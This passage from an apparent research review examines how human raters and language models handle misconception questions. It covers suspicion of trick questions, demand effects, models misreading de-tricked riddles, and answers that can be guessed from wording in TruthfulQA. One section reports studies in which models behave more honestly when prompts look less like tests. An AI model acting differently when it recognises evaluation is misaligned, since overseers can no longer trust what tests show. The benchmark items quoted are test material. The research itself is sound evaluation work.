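| 3. Geography | 46% | 47% |
| 4. Geography, correct answer shown | 61% | 42% |
| 5. Puzzles | 45% | 20% |

In the first three experiments, participants did about as well as guessing at telling misleading questions from ordinary ones. The geography questions were a fairly weak test because the gap in accuracy was not large. Students were right on 38 percent of the misleading questions and 61 percent of the ordinary ones. But when Koriat kept only the most lopsided questions, students still called 36 percent of the misleading ones and 41 percent of the ordinary ones deceptive. The gap in accuracy was much larger for the lines and shapes, and people couldn't tell misleading items from ordinary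 ones there either.

Koriat's explanation is that when people don't already know an answer, they infer it from cues in memory that usually lead to the right answer. Someone asked whether Toronto or Venice is farther north may think of Canadian winters and Italian summers and choose Toronto, although Venice is slightly farther north. The same kind of reasoning works for most pairs of cities, so it feels no different when it fails. In the puzzles, the tempting answer comes from a shortcut, while the right one takes deliberate work, and people seem to have some sense that the shortcut is too easy. Koriat calls the comparison with the puzzles only suggestive, because he could not independently establish which kind of thinking produced each error.

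Suppose that raters in an explanation test reverse their answers on exactly the items they call deceptive. Without suspicion, they would be right on 10 percent of the misconception items and 90 percent of the ordinary ones in the model's balanced set, or 50 percent overall. After the reversals, they would be right on 49 percent of the set with the discrimination that Koriat found for geography, and on 60 percent with the discrimination he found for puzzles.

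Even that is too pessimistic, because people don't reverse their answer every time they call an item deceptive. In the first two experiments, Koriat also asked the warned participants for their own answers. The next table compares their answers with those other people gave to the same pairs in the earlier study. The last column, which is not from Koriat, uses the model's two-answer formula to calculate the rate of reversal that would produce each change.

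| Type of pair | Right without a warning | Right after a warning | Implied rate of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, ordinary | 82% | 76% | 9% |
| Experiment 1, misleading | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Experiment 2, ordinary | 79% | 72% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, misleading | 25% | 29% | 7% |

The students called about half of the pairs deceptive but seem to have changed their answers on only about a tenth. These figures may be consistent, since a person can believe that a pair fools most people and still trust her own answer. The change was about as large on ordinary pairs as on misleading ones, as it would be if the students were mildly suspicious of every pair. Some of the change may not reflect students reversing their answers, because Koriat had sorted the pairs by earlier participants' answers, and a new group would tend to give slightly less extreme results even without a warning.

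Koriat's averages leave out two of the 20 people in the second experiment, who called every pair of lines and 29 of the 30 pairs of shapes deceptive, although he had told them that half were. Excluding them makes sense for his question, but in a test of explanations they would be the raters to worry about, and they are not a negligible share of the sample.

These experiments also bear on the earlier worry that raters might keep the answers they feel surest of and so reverse mainly on myths. In the first experiment, average confidence was about 71 percent on the ordinary pairs and 70 percent on the misleading ones, so a rater who reversed her least certain answers would reverse both types at nearly the same rate. On the misleading geography questions, students who were wrong were more confident (70 percent) than those who were right (66 percent), so reversing low-confidence answers would change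 a larger share of the few correct answers than of the popular wrong ones.

Once the students in the fourth experiment knew the correct answers, they could tell fairly well which questions would mislead other people, presumably by noticing which answers surprised them. Researchers who build a misconception test always know the answers, so the trick will look more obvious to them than to their raters.

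Popular myths may not behave like the geography questions. People probably learn about learning styles from teachers and magazines, which are right about most things, so the belief would feel like any other fact. But some myths are widely known to be myths. A rater who once read that we don't use only ten percent of our brains may recognize the question immediately, which nobody could do with an obscure comparison of two cities. Koriat's results therefore count against the idea that people can sense when their own belief is a misconception, but they don't rule out that raters recognize some items they have met before.

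### Guessing what the study is about

Participants can also guess the purpose of a study and adjust their answers to fit. The cues they guess from are called demand characteristics, an idea the American psychologist Martin Orne introduced in 1962. Orne explains in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls* (1969) that people think about the experiment they are taking part in, and that these thoughts may change how they behave. Psychologists had responded by hiding the purposes of their studies with techniques he describes as ingenious and "sometimes even diabolical".

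Demand is related to suspicion of a trick, but a suspicious rater thinks the obvious answer is wrong, while a rater who responds to demand thinks she knows what the researcher hopes to see. Demand changes her answer only if she guesses the study's purpose, wants to act on her guess, and can tell which answer would serve that purpose.

In a test of explanations, raters answer differently depending on what they think the study is about. A rater who thinks it is about gullibility can make a good impression by rejecting whatever most people believe, which amounts to reversal. One who thinks it is about how persuasive AI can be may try to help by agreeing with every explanation she reads. She will then approve of true and false explanations alike if she sees them one at a time, but if she has to choose between two, wanting to help gives her no reason to prefer either.

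Researchers can estimate how large such effects might be by telling only some participants what the study is expected to find and comparing the two groups' answers. Stating the hypothesis outright should usually change people's answers at least as much as a vague hint would, so the difference between the groups gives a rough upper limit on the effect of accidental cues.

*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 such comparisons from 52 studies. On average, participants shifted toward the stated hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), a small effect that varied considerably between studies.

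To estimate roughly how this effect would change answers to a misconception item, suppose that people's leanings toward the true answer follow a bell curve, and that 10 percent lean far enough to choose it. Shifting everyone 0.21 standard deviations toward the truth would raise that share to 14 percent, and a shift at the upper end of the interval would raise it to 17 percent. In the model, these shifts correspond to reversal rates of about 5 and 8 percent.

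Large online studies give even less reason for concern. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are robust to demand effects. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports on 2,254 people who divided money with a stranger, judged a moral dilemma, or took part in an exercise meant to change their attitudes toward a group. Telling them the hypothesis made no detectable difference to their responses.

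These three tasks have no factually correct answer, so nobody could look clever by spotting a trick. With a list of myths, participants can do so on every question, and they may want to avoid looking foolish more than they want to please a researcher. Averages from other kinds of experiment might therefore understate the effect in a misconception test.

Readers of a published test often can't judge this for themselves. In *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, Klein and Doyen examined the methods sections of articles in two psychology journals and found that they usually included little or no information about circumstances that could create demand characteristics.

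### What this means for people who rate explanations

None of these experiments measured how often people reverse their answers while rating explanations, so the likely rate has to be inferred from how such rating tasks work.

Many tasks begin with instructions that mention errors, such as a note that some explanations are wrong. Koriat's warnings were at least as direct, and the reversal rate with them was about 10 percent. At that rate, a mirroring explainer would support the truth on 18 percent of the strong misconception items in the model, up from 10 percent without reversals, and a researcher would still easily detect the mirroring.

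Instructions that reveal what kind of question to expect are a much bigger problem. Koriat's participants did badly because they had to work out which items in a mixed list were deceptive. If a researcher tells raters that the test is about common misconceptions, and every item is one, they can reject the popular answer each time without having to tell the items apart. The study's title or recruitment notice could also give this away.

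Feedback after each item creates a similar problem more gradually. On a set made only of strong misconceptions, a rater may get nine of the first ten items wrong. If she learns this, it makes sense for her to reverse her answer to the eleventh, especially if she earns a bonus for accuracy. On a balanced set, she learns from feedback that she is right about half of the time, so she gains nothing by reversing every answer.

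But feedback could also teach her to tell the two types of item apart. Like the students in Koriat's fourth experiment, she finds out which answers are surprising. After enough items, she may notice that those with surprising answers tend to be about health or the brain, or that they are worded in a particular way. She could then reverse her answer only on items like those, even in a balanced set.

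Without feedback from the researcher, a run of misconception items shouldn't make a rater who believes the misconceptions suspicious, because she doesn't know she is getting the items wrong. But after reading five convincing corrections in a row, she has learned from the explanations that the obvious answer tends to be wrong on this test. Raters would then become suspicious fastest when they read a truth-tracking explainer, and hardly at all when they read a mirroring explainer that keeps agreeing with them.

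Learned suspicion could distort a comparison in which the same people rate two systems. Raters who start with a truth-tracking explainer would already be suspicious when they reach the second system, while raters who start with a mirroring explainer would still hold their misconceptions. The mirroring explainer could look more truthful when it comes second, only because it would be agreeing with raters who now expect the popular answer to be wrong.

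## Do language models expect a trick where there is none?

Language models often answer a plain question as if it were a trick question, at least when it closely resembles a famous trick question. People tend to make the opposite mistake of missing a real trick. The clearest evidence comes from riddles, because changing a few words can remove the trick while leaving the rest unchanged.

### Riddles with the trick removed

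In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. This is possible because his horse is named Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is no trick. Lin and colleagues made similar trick-free versions of TruthfulQA questions.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and wrote a twin for each. They asked nine language models each of the 60 questions ten times, in a separate conversation each time, and requested one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people at Princeton University, who each answered three riddles and three twins on paper, in random order and with no time limit.

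| | Right on riddles | Right on de-tricked twins |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

These scores count any answer that logically resolves the question. The pattern was the same when the researchers accepted only the intended answers. The comparison on the riddles favors the models because many of the riddles were probably in their training data, whereas the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle.

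The researchers also recorded whether each answer took the question literally or looked for a trick, such as a pun or a hidden meaning. People looked for a trick in 63 percent of the riddles but only 12 percent of the twins. The models did so in 83 percent of the riddles and 50 percent of the twins. Looking for a trick accounted for 91 percent of the models' errors on the twins.

Some of the twins are odd enough that it might be reasonable to suspect a catch. One asks what you call a fly with wings, and the expected answer is "a fly". But people saw the same odd questions and got four out of five right.

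The models differed widely. The last column of the next table shows how many of the 30 riddles each model could complete almost word for word from the first 40 percent of the words.

| Model | Right on riddles | Right on twins | Riddles completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
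| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

Fascendini and colleagues also give estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in riddle difficulty. The contrast at the top of the table is even sharper in these estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 98.8 percent on the riddles to 30.1 percent on the twins, while Gemini 3.1 Pro falls only from 97.8 to 91.1 percent.

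Memorizing a riddle helped a model solve that riddle but hurt its accuracy on the twin. With each standard deviation closer a model's completion came to the original text, its odds of solving the riddle rose by 43 percent and its odds of answering the twin correctly fell by 24 percent. For a model of average accuracy, that would be a rise from about 85 to 89 percent on the riddle and a fall from about 51 to 44 percent on the twin.

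But remembering riddles well doesn't necessarily lead to mistakes on the twins. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same number of riddles from memory, yet their scores on the twins differed by 51 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have responded to the changed words, and it is unclear why the other models so often didn't.

One possible reason is extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used it, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and ran the others on default settings, so some of those may have reasoned first.

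### Does reasoning first help?

Extended reasoning could help a model detect that the trick is missing, but it could also lead the model back to the familiar solution. Studies of reasoning models have found signs of both.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made trivial versions of 97 well-known logic puzzles. In one of the originals, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The question is whether they can all become the same color. They can't, but proving it takes some math. In the trivial version, there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, and the answer is an easy yes, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both will turn maroon.

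| Model | Extended reasoning | Right on puzzles | Right on trivial versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Yes | 87.6% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3% | 19.6% |

The reasoning models did better on the trivial versions, but all of them still scored lower on these than on the hard puzzles. Human annotators read o1's 97 solutions to the trivial versions and found steps or assumptions carried over from the original puzzle in 38. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution nearly identical to the original puzzle's.

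Reasoning models differ from other models in more than their reasoning, so testing one model with reasoning on and off is more informative. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, using 80 simplified puzzles. With reasoning on, accuracy fell from 68 to 37 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 73 to 53 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stayed at 66 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 80 questions cover only ten classic puzzles, so a model that kept giving the familiar solution to one or two of them could lose many points.

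Qwen3-32B often overrode the conditions of a question after taking them in, so the errors didn't usually come from misreading. A grading model judged that it had taken in the conditions in 96 percent of its attempts with reasoning, compared with 84 percent without. One puzzle is based on the Fibonacci sequence, in which a pair of rabbits keeps multiplying, but says that this pair is permanently infertile. A reasoning model decided this must mean "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth. Another puzzle explicitly says that it isn't the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and a model dismissed the statement as a typo.

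Simple questions can trigger the same habit if they sound like a famous paradox. The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gave models a question that described a room of people and the chance that two of them share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one. Models often began by saying that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, then tried to apply its mathematics. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer.

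Reasoning helps more when a question has a trap. *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models, each with and without reasoning, on 50 standard probability problems and 20 counterintuitive ones. The models averaged 96 percent on the standard problems and 59 percent on the counterintuitive ones. Almost all of them did better on the counterintuitive problems with reasoning on, and the best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 percent.

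One of the counterintuitive problems reverses the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks a door, the host opens another that he knows doesn't hide the car, and the contestant doubles her chance of winning by switching to the remaining door.

In the reversed version, one door hides a car and the other two hide sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which only she can recognize, and the host reveals the other sheep. If she picked the door with her sheep, he had to reveal the other one. If she picked the car, he could have revealed either sheep, and would have revealed the one he did only half the time. Her door is therefore twice as likely as the other closed door to hide her sheep, so she should stay, but several models told her to switch.

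The mistake here looks like the one made on de-tricked twins, since switching is the well-known answer to the famous version of the problem. But this problem isn't strictly a de-tricked twin, because the right answer takes some working out.

### Remembered answers or a general expectation of tricks?

The answer to the familiar riddle "Feed me I live, give me water I die" is fire. In its twin, water makes the thing thrive, so the answer is a plant. A model that still answers "fire" has probably recalled the original, while one that makes up new wordplay seems to expect riddles to have tricks in general. Both models get the twin wrong, but their errors would affect a misconception test differently.

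A model that has memorized the corrections to famous myths will get the misconception items right and has no reason to miss an ordinary item, such as whether vigorous exercise can improve mental function. Only a question that closely resembles a myth would reveal that the model is relying on recall, so a balanced test could miss the problem completely. A model that expects tricks in general, by contrast, would make errors on ordinary items too.

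There is good evidence for recall. One piece is the effect of memorization on the twins. Another comes from Malek and colleagues, who reworded 64 of their trivial puzzles. The chameleons, for instance, became soccer fans who switch teams whenever they meet a rival. The logic stayed the same, but the text no longer matched the famous puzzle. All nine models did better after the rewording, by 5 to 19 percentage points. On average they got 68 percent of the original puzzles right, 52 percent of the trivial versions and 62 percent of the reworded trivial versions.

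Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the first drafts of these rewordings, and the researchers checked and sometimes edited them. The new versions may therefore have been clearer as well as less familiar.

Results on the paradox questions also suggest that the models were relying on recall. When Gema and colleagues inserted irrelevant mathematical statements into some of these questions, accuracy tended to rise, most of all for o3, apparently because the extra statements made the famous paradox harder to recognize. If the models expected anything mathematical to be difficult, accuracy should have fallen.

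Recall may not explain everything, because the models still got 38 percent of the reworded trivial puzzles wrong. In another task, Gema and colleagues asked how many fruits a person has if she has an apple and an orange, and surrounded the question with irrelevant probability statements. There was no famous puzzle to recall, but with five such statements DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from about 70 percent in its shortest attempts to 30 percent in its longest. The model may have expected such a question to be hard, or the numbers may have distracted it.

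The riddle results are also inconclusive. Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3.5 could complete at most a tenth of the riddles from memory but still missed 43 to 50 percent of the twins. However, a model can learn a riddle's answer without memorizing its exact wording, and Qwen3.5 produced close paraphrases of many of the riddles.

Researchers could test this better by writing riddles that no model could have seen, along with a twin for each. Models that rely on recall should have no special trouble with these twins, while models that expect tricks should still look for tricks in them. Recording the wrong answers would also help, because Fascendini and colleagues' scoring separates literal answers from inventive ones but doesn't show how many of the inventive ones were the remembered answer to the original riddle.

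A researcher could also ask the same plain question after a run of trick questions and after a run of ordinary ones, to test whether the earlier questions lead a model to treat the plain one as a trick. This effect could not arise in the riddle study, where each question came in a fresh conversation, but it could when a model rates a whole set of misconception items in one conversation.

### Telling a model that a question may be a trick

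The most direct way to study suspicion in a model is to induce it by warning the model that a question may be a trick, then measuring its accuracy on both trick and plain questions. As with people, new errors on the plain questions would be a sign of suspicion of questions in general.

The older study *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one version of GPT-3 could tell tricky questions from plain ones. Annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, such as how many eyes the sun has, and minimally edited each to make a plain version with a true premise. When the model labeled the questions as tricky or not without seeing any examples, it caught 98.5 percent of the tricky ones, but its overall accuracy was only 53.2 percent. Since half of the questions were plain, it must have called about 92 percent of those tricky too. After seeing two example pairs,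 it caught 88 percent of the tricky questions and wrongly flagged about 38 percent of the plain ones.

Hu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, MACAW, to spot false premises, using pairs that each matched a tricky question with a similar ordinary one. Before this training, the model objected to none of the ordinary questions in another dataset. After training on 256 pairs, it called 24 percent of them tricky, and after 1,187 pairs, 13 percent, even though half the

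 questions in each pair were ordinary. Adding questions from the other dataset to the training reduced false alarms to below 2 percent, and the model still caught 72 to 86 percent of the false premises. These models are long out of date, but the result suggests that training a model on trick questions can make it treat ordinary questions as tricky.

Instead of warning the model, Jang and colleagues reassured Qwen3-32B that a problem contained no typos and told it to follow the instructions as written. They tested three versions of this hint on 34 competition math problems with changed conditions, and on the unchanged originals. Accuracy on the changed problems rose from 30 percent without a hint to between 36 and 43 percent with one. On the originals, it was 73 percent without a hint and between 70 and 76 percent with one. The margins of error were about seven points, so only the best hint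 made a convincing difference, and even with that hint the model got most of the changed problems wrong.

Cutting the reasoning short had a larger effect. The tightest limit raised accuracy on the changed problems to 51 percent but lowered it on the originals from 73 to 29 percent.

### Models as writers, judges and audiences

In a test of explanations, a language model can write the explanations, judge them, or stand in for the human audience. A tendency to expect or recall a trick causes a different error in each role.

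Suppose the audience believes the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. A de-tricked twin of the Moon question might ask whether the wall is visible from a nearby hill. The next table shows which answer each kind of writer would support.

| Writer | Visible from the Moon? (true answer: no) | Visible from a nearby hill? (true answer: yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking explainer | No | Yes |
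| Mirroring explainer | Yes | Yes |
| Explainer that assumes a trick | No | No |

Only the question about the hill shows which explainer assumes a trick. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.6 looks slightly better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the riddles, and the large difference between them appears only on the twins.

A real model may not fail on a question as easy as the one about the hill. The evidence comes from riddles and puzzles, whose answers often depend on a single odd detail. A popular myth is a claim about the world, so a model may have learned many related facts that would keep it from making this mistake. To find out, researchers would have to write twins for the myths.

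A language model judge that assumes a trick makes the same mistake as a suspicious human rater. Given two explanations of the view from the hill, it would pick the false one.

Researchers can avoid much of this by giving the judge an answer key. Fascendini and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the models' answers to the riddles and twins. Its instructions included the accepted answers, so it didn't have to solve them. On a sample of 240 answers, its scores agreed closely with a human coder's. But a key doesn't help when the study is meant to test which explanations convince the judge without one.

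A judge can also err in the opposite direction, by accepting the popular wrong answer. Avena and colleagues added a user's wrong answer that matched a typical human error to their counterintuitive problems, and the models' accuracy fell by 11 percent relative to their earlier scores. Accuracy fell by 34 percent when the wrong answer came with a faulty explanation that another model had produced. A persuasive argument for the popular error may therefore outweigh any suspicion that the popular answer is wrong.

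Using a model as a stand-in for the audience can mislead a researcher about what people believe. On the riddles, an explainer that mirrored the nine models would have supported the right answer 85 percent of the time, but one that mirrored the 100 people would have done so only half the time. On the twins, the figures would be 51 percent for the models and 80 percent for the people. A researcher who used the models to choose items would discard many riddles that do fool people, and might mistake plain questions for ones that reveal misconceptions.

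However, the models in that study had no instructions to answer as a typical person would. Such instructions might bring their answers closer to the human pattern.

### Recognizing the question as part of a test

A model may also recognize that a misconception question is part of a test and behave differently for that reason, whether or not it suspects a trick. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in six open models. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and calibrated it partly on TruthfulQA questions.

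The best probe for each model correctly ranked a prompt from a test against one from an ordinary conversation more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the test prompts in this final check came from MASK, a test of honesty, so the result doesn't establish that the models recognize misconception questions. The probes may also have picked up on formatting, which *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found to explain much of the apparent ability to recognize tests.

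In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) rewrote 371 role-play prompts to look less like tests and more like ordinary use, and found that models behaved better. Across six models, the share of honest responses rose by an average of 12.6 percentage points, the share of deceptive ones fell by 25.5 points, and refusals rose by 12.8 points.

These prompts weren't misconception questions, and the rewriting sometimes changed more than the style. In one original prompt, the model plays an employee who spreads rumors about a rival and has to write the employee's next line. In the rewritten version, a user asks for advice on spreading the rumors. A model might refuse to give a user such advice but be willing to play a dishonest character, so part of the improvement may come from the change of task. Even so, a researcher who finds that a model recognizes TruthfulQA shouldn't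 assume that its answers there are more truthful than in ordinary use.

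## Can the right answer be picked out from wording alone?

A test-taker can often beat chance by looking only at the wording of the answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues measured this in *Judging by the Cover* (2026), using a version of TruthfulQA that offers one true and one false answer to each question. The true answer opens with a negation, such as "no" or "nothing", 25 percent of the time, and the false one 6 percent. Someone who picked the negation when only one answer opened with one, and otherwise guessed at random, would get about 60 percent right without knowing anything about the subjects of the questions.

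An opening negation is a surface cue, a feature of wording that lets someone predict the right answer without knowing the subject. Such cues arise almost automatically in sets of misconception items, because a myth usually claims that something happens, for instance that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach, and the correction usually says that it doesn't. In TruthfulQA, the word "nothing" appears in 61 of the 790 true answers and in none of the false ones. True answers may also be longer and contain more hedges, such as "usually" or "probably", because facts tend to have exceptions that the myth leaves out. These two differences are small in TruthfulQA, where true answers average 9.4 words and false ones 8.6, and hedges are rare in both.

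### Two rules for the multiple-choice version

Namjoo and colleagues credit Turner and Kurzeja (2025) with the first demonstration on TruthfulQA, which used logic rather than word counts. Turner and Kurzeja studied 256 questions from the original multiple-choice version, in which one answer is correct and several are wrong, and described two rules for picking the correct answer from the answer options alone.

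One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. One answer says it can't, and the other three say that it can, that miracles allow it, and that Jesus did it.

The first rule eliminates any answer that would make another answer true as well. If Jesus turned water into wine, then water can be turned into wine, so the plain "yes" would also be correct. The question has only one correct answer, so the answers about Jesus and miracles must both be wrong. That leaves the plain "yes" and the "no".

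The second rule is to pick the odd one out. Three of the four answers are versions of "yes", so the test-taker chooses "no", which TruthfulQA counts as correct.

Turner and Kurzeja calculated that a test-taker who used whichever rule left fewer answers, then guessed among those, would score 79.6 percent, compared with 22.4 percent for random guessing. The theoretical score of 79.6 percent may be slightly too high because of a mistake in how they first applied the elimination rule. When they had the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the rules with the questions hidden, it scored 66.6 percent.

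The rules work because many of the false answers are paraphrases of one another. Lin and colleagues wrote them that way to help graders recognize different phrasings in free-form replies. Their multiple-choice scoring measured the probability a model assigned to each answer separately, so the model was never given the answers together. Other researchers later gave models all the answers at once, which made the two rules usable.

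### The two-option version

Lin and Evans, with James Chua, responded in 2025 with the two-option version, which has too few answers for one to be the odd one out. They chose each false answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length.

They also compared models on the old and new versions and found very similar scores, with nearly all models doing somewhat better on the new one. The researchers argued that if models had been using the extra answers as clues, capable models should have done better on the old version. But guessing alone gets 50 percent on the new version, which has two options per question, and only about 22 percent on the old one. A model could therefore have lost the clues and still scored higher, so the comparison doesn't show whether models had used them.

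In the new version, too, the true answer can often be guessed from wording alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on half of the answer pairs and tested it on the other half, without showing it any questions. It picked the true answer 83 percent of the time.

Wording can't explain all of that score. One pair is "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach". Anyone who knows a little biology can choose correctly without seeing the question. The 83 percent therefore reflects both knowledge of the facts and knowledge of the test's style, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

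### Six features of wording

To separate the two, Namjoo and colleagues built a classifier with no factual knowledge. It reduces each answer to six numbers and combines them by logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is true. They trained it on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every question had been tested once. It labeled 68.9 percent of the answers correctly.

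They also report the classifier's AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With all six features, the AUC was 0.715. The table shows the effect of removing one feature at a time.

| Feature | What it measures | AUC without it |
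|---|---|---|
| Opening negation | Whether the answer starts with a phrase such as "no" or "there is no" | 0.714 |
| Negation count | How many negation words it contains | 0.641 |
| Hedging rate | Hedges as a share of all words | 0.707 |
| Word count | How long it is | 0.709 |
| Average word length | How long its words are | 0.690 |
| Word variety | Different words as a share of all words | 0.718 |

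Removing the opening-negation feature alone makes almost no difference because the negation count still includes opening negations. Removing both features lowers the AUC to 0.592, so most of the pattern comes from denial, and hedging and length add little.

Longer answers are slightly more likely to be true in TruthfulQA, but the pattern is reversed in HaluEval QA, a set of correct and made-up answers. There, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3, and the same six features reach an AUC of 0.973. A test-taker who had learned from TruthfulQA to favor longer answers would do badly on HaluEval QA, because the link between length and truth depends on the habits of the people or programs that wrote the answers.

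In a test of explanations, ordinary items whose true answer is "yes" reveal raters who always prefer the denial, as well as those who suspect every item of being a trick. But they don't protect against every cue. If the true explanation is longer for both ordinary and misconception items, a rater who always picks the longer one will be right every time without knowing the subject.

### Removing the pairs that give the answer away

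Namjoo and colleagues then used the classifier to clean the set. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, works as follows:

1. For each pair and each feature, subtract the false answer's value from the true answer's, and divide by the feature's standard deviation so that the features are comparable.
2. Average these gaps over all the pairs to find which way the set leans on each feature, for example towards more negations in true answers.
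3. Train the classifier on the set to find how much weight it gives each feature.
4. Score each pair by adding up weight × gap, ignoring signs, over the features on which the pair leans the same way as the whole set.
5. Remove the pair with the highest score, then recalculate everything for the pairs that remain.
6. Repeat until the AUC, measured on questions held out of training, is 0.53 or less.
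7. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that can return without pushing the AUC above 0.53.

If a pair's true answer begins "No, there is no evidence" and its false answer contains no negation, the pair gets a high score and is likely to be removed. Neither answer in the watermelon pair contains a negation, so the negation features add nothing to its score.

Recalculating the scores after each removal makes a large difference. When the researchers scored every pair once at the start and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The full procedure kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. On the pairs it kept, the AUC was 0.528 and the classifier labeled 52.2 percent of answers correctly.

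Models rank in much the same order on the pruned set as on the full one. Across 14 open models, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.915, where 1 would mean an identical order. For random sets of 476 pairs, the correlation with the full set averaged 0.961, and 0.915 is near the low end of their range.

Pruning also changes the test's mix of topics. TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category keeps 78 of its 100 pairs, but psychology keeps only 6 of 19, superstitions 6 of 22 and nutrition 3 of 16. All nine pairs labeled "Subjective" stay, although Lin and colleagues considered such questions very unlikely to fool people. A researcher studying beliefs about the mind or diet would lose many of the most relevant questions, probably because the natural answer to those questions is a denial.

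A low AUC on six features also doesn't rule out other cues, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. Filtering a test against one way of guessing can leave it open to another, as happened with HellaSwag, in which models choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Other researchers had selected a subset, GoldenSwag, partly because models did worse on it when prompted with the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it reached 93 percent on GoldenSwag, compared with 87 percent on the original.

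### When the cues point to the myth

A classifier that has learned only how true answers are typically worded should make mistakes on false answers worded the same way. Namjoo and colleagues tested this with 131 new pairs of true and false answers about popular misconceptions. They had a language model make each false answer longer and hedged, with a negation at the start, and each true answer a short positive statement. For a question about juice cleanses, the true answer is that healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

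They then trained nine classifiers to recognize true answers. Each used an existing language model to turn the text into numbers and logistic regression to classify the result. They trained each classifier on the full TruthfulQA set, on 476 randomly chosen pairs, and on the 476 pairs left after pruning. Comparing the two smaller sets shows whether any improvement comes from the pruning and not just from having fewer examples.

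| Language model in the classifier | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on 476 pruned pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 44.4% | 63.4% |
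| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| BGE-Multi-Gemma2 | 63.4% | 63.4% | 68.7% |

Five of the nine fell below 50 percent after training on the full set. With 131 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 41 and 59 percent, so only the first two are clearly worse than guessing. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong, which the design of the pairs guaranteed.

These classifiers had learned a form of reversal from TruthfulQA, where the denial is usually true. They hadn't learned enough about the subjects to identify the exceptions, so they selected the myth when it was worded as a denial.

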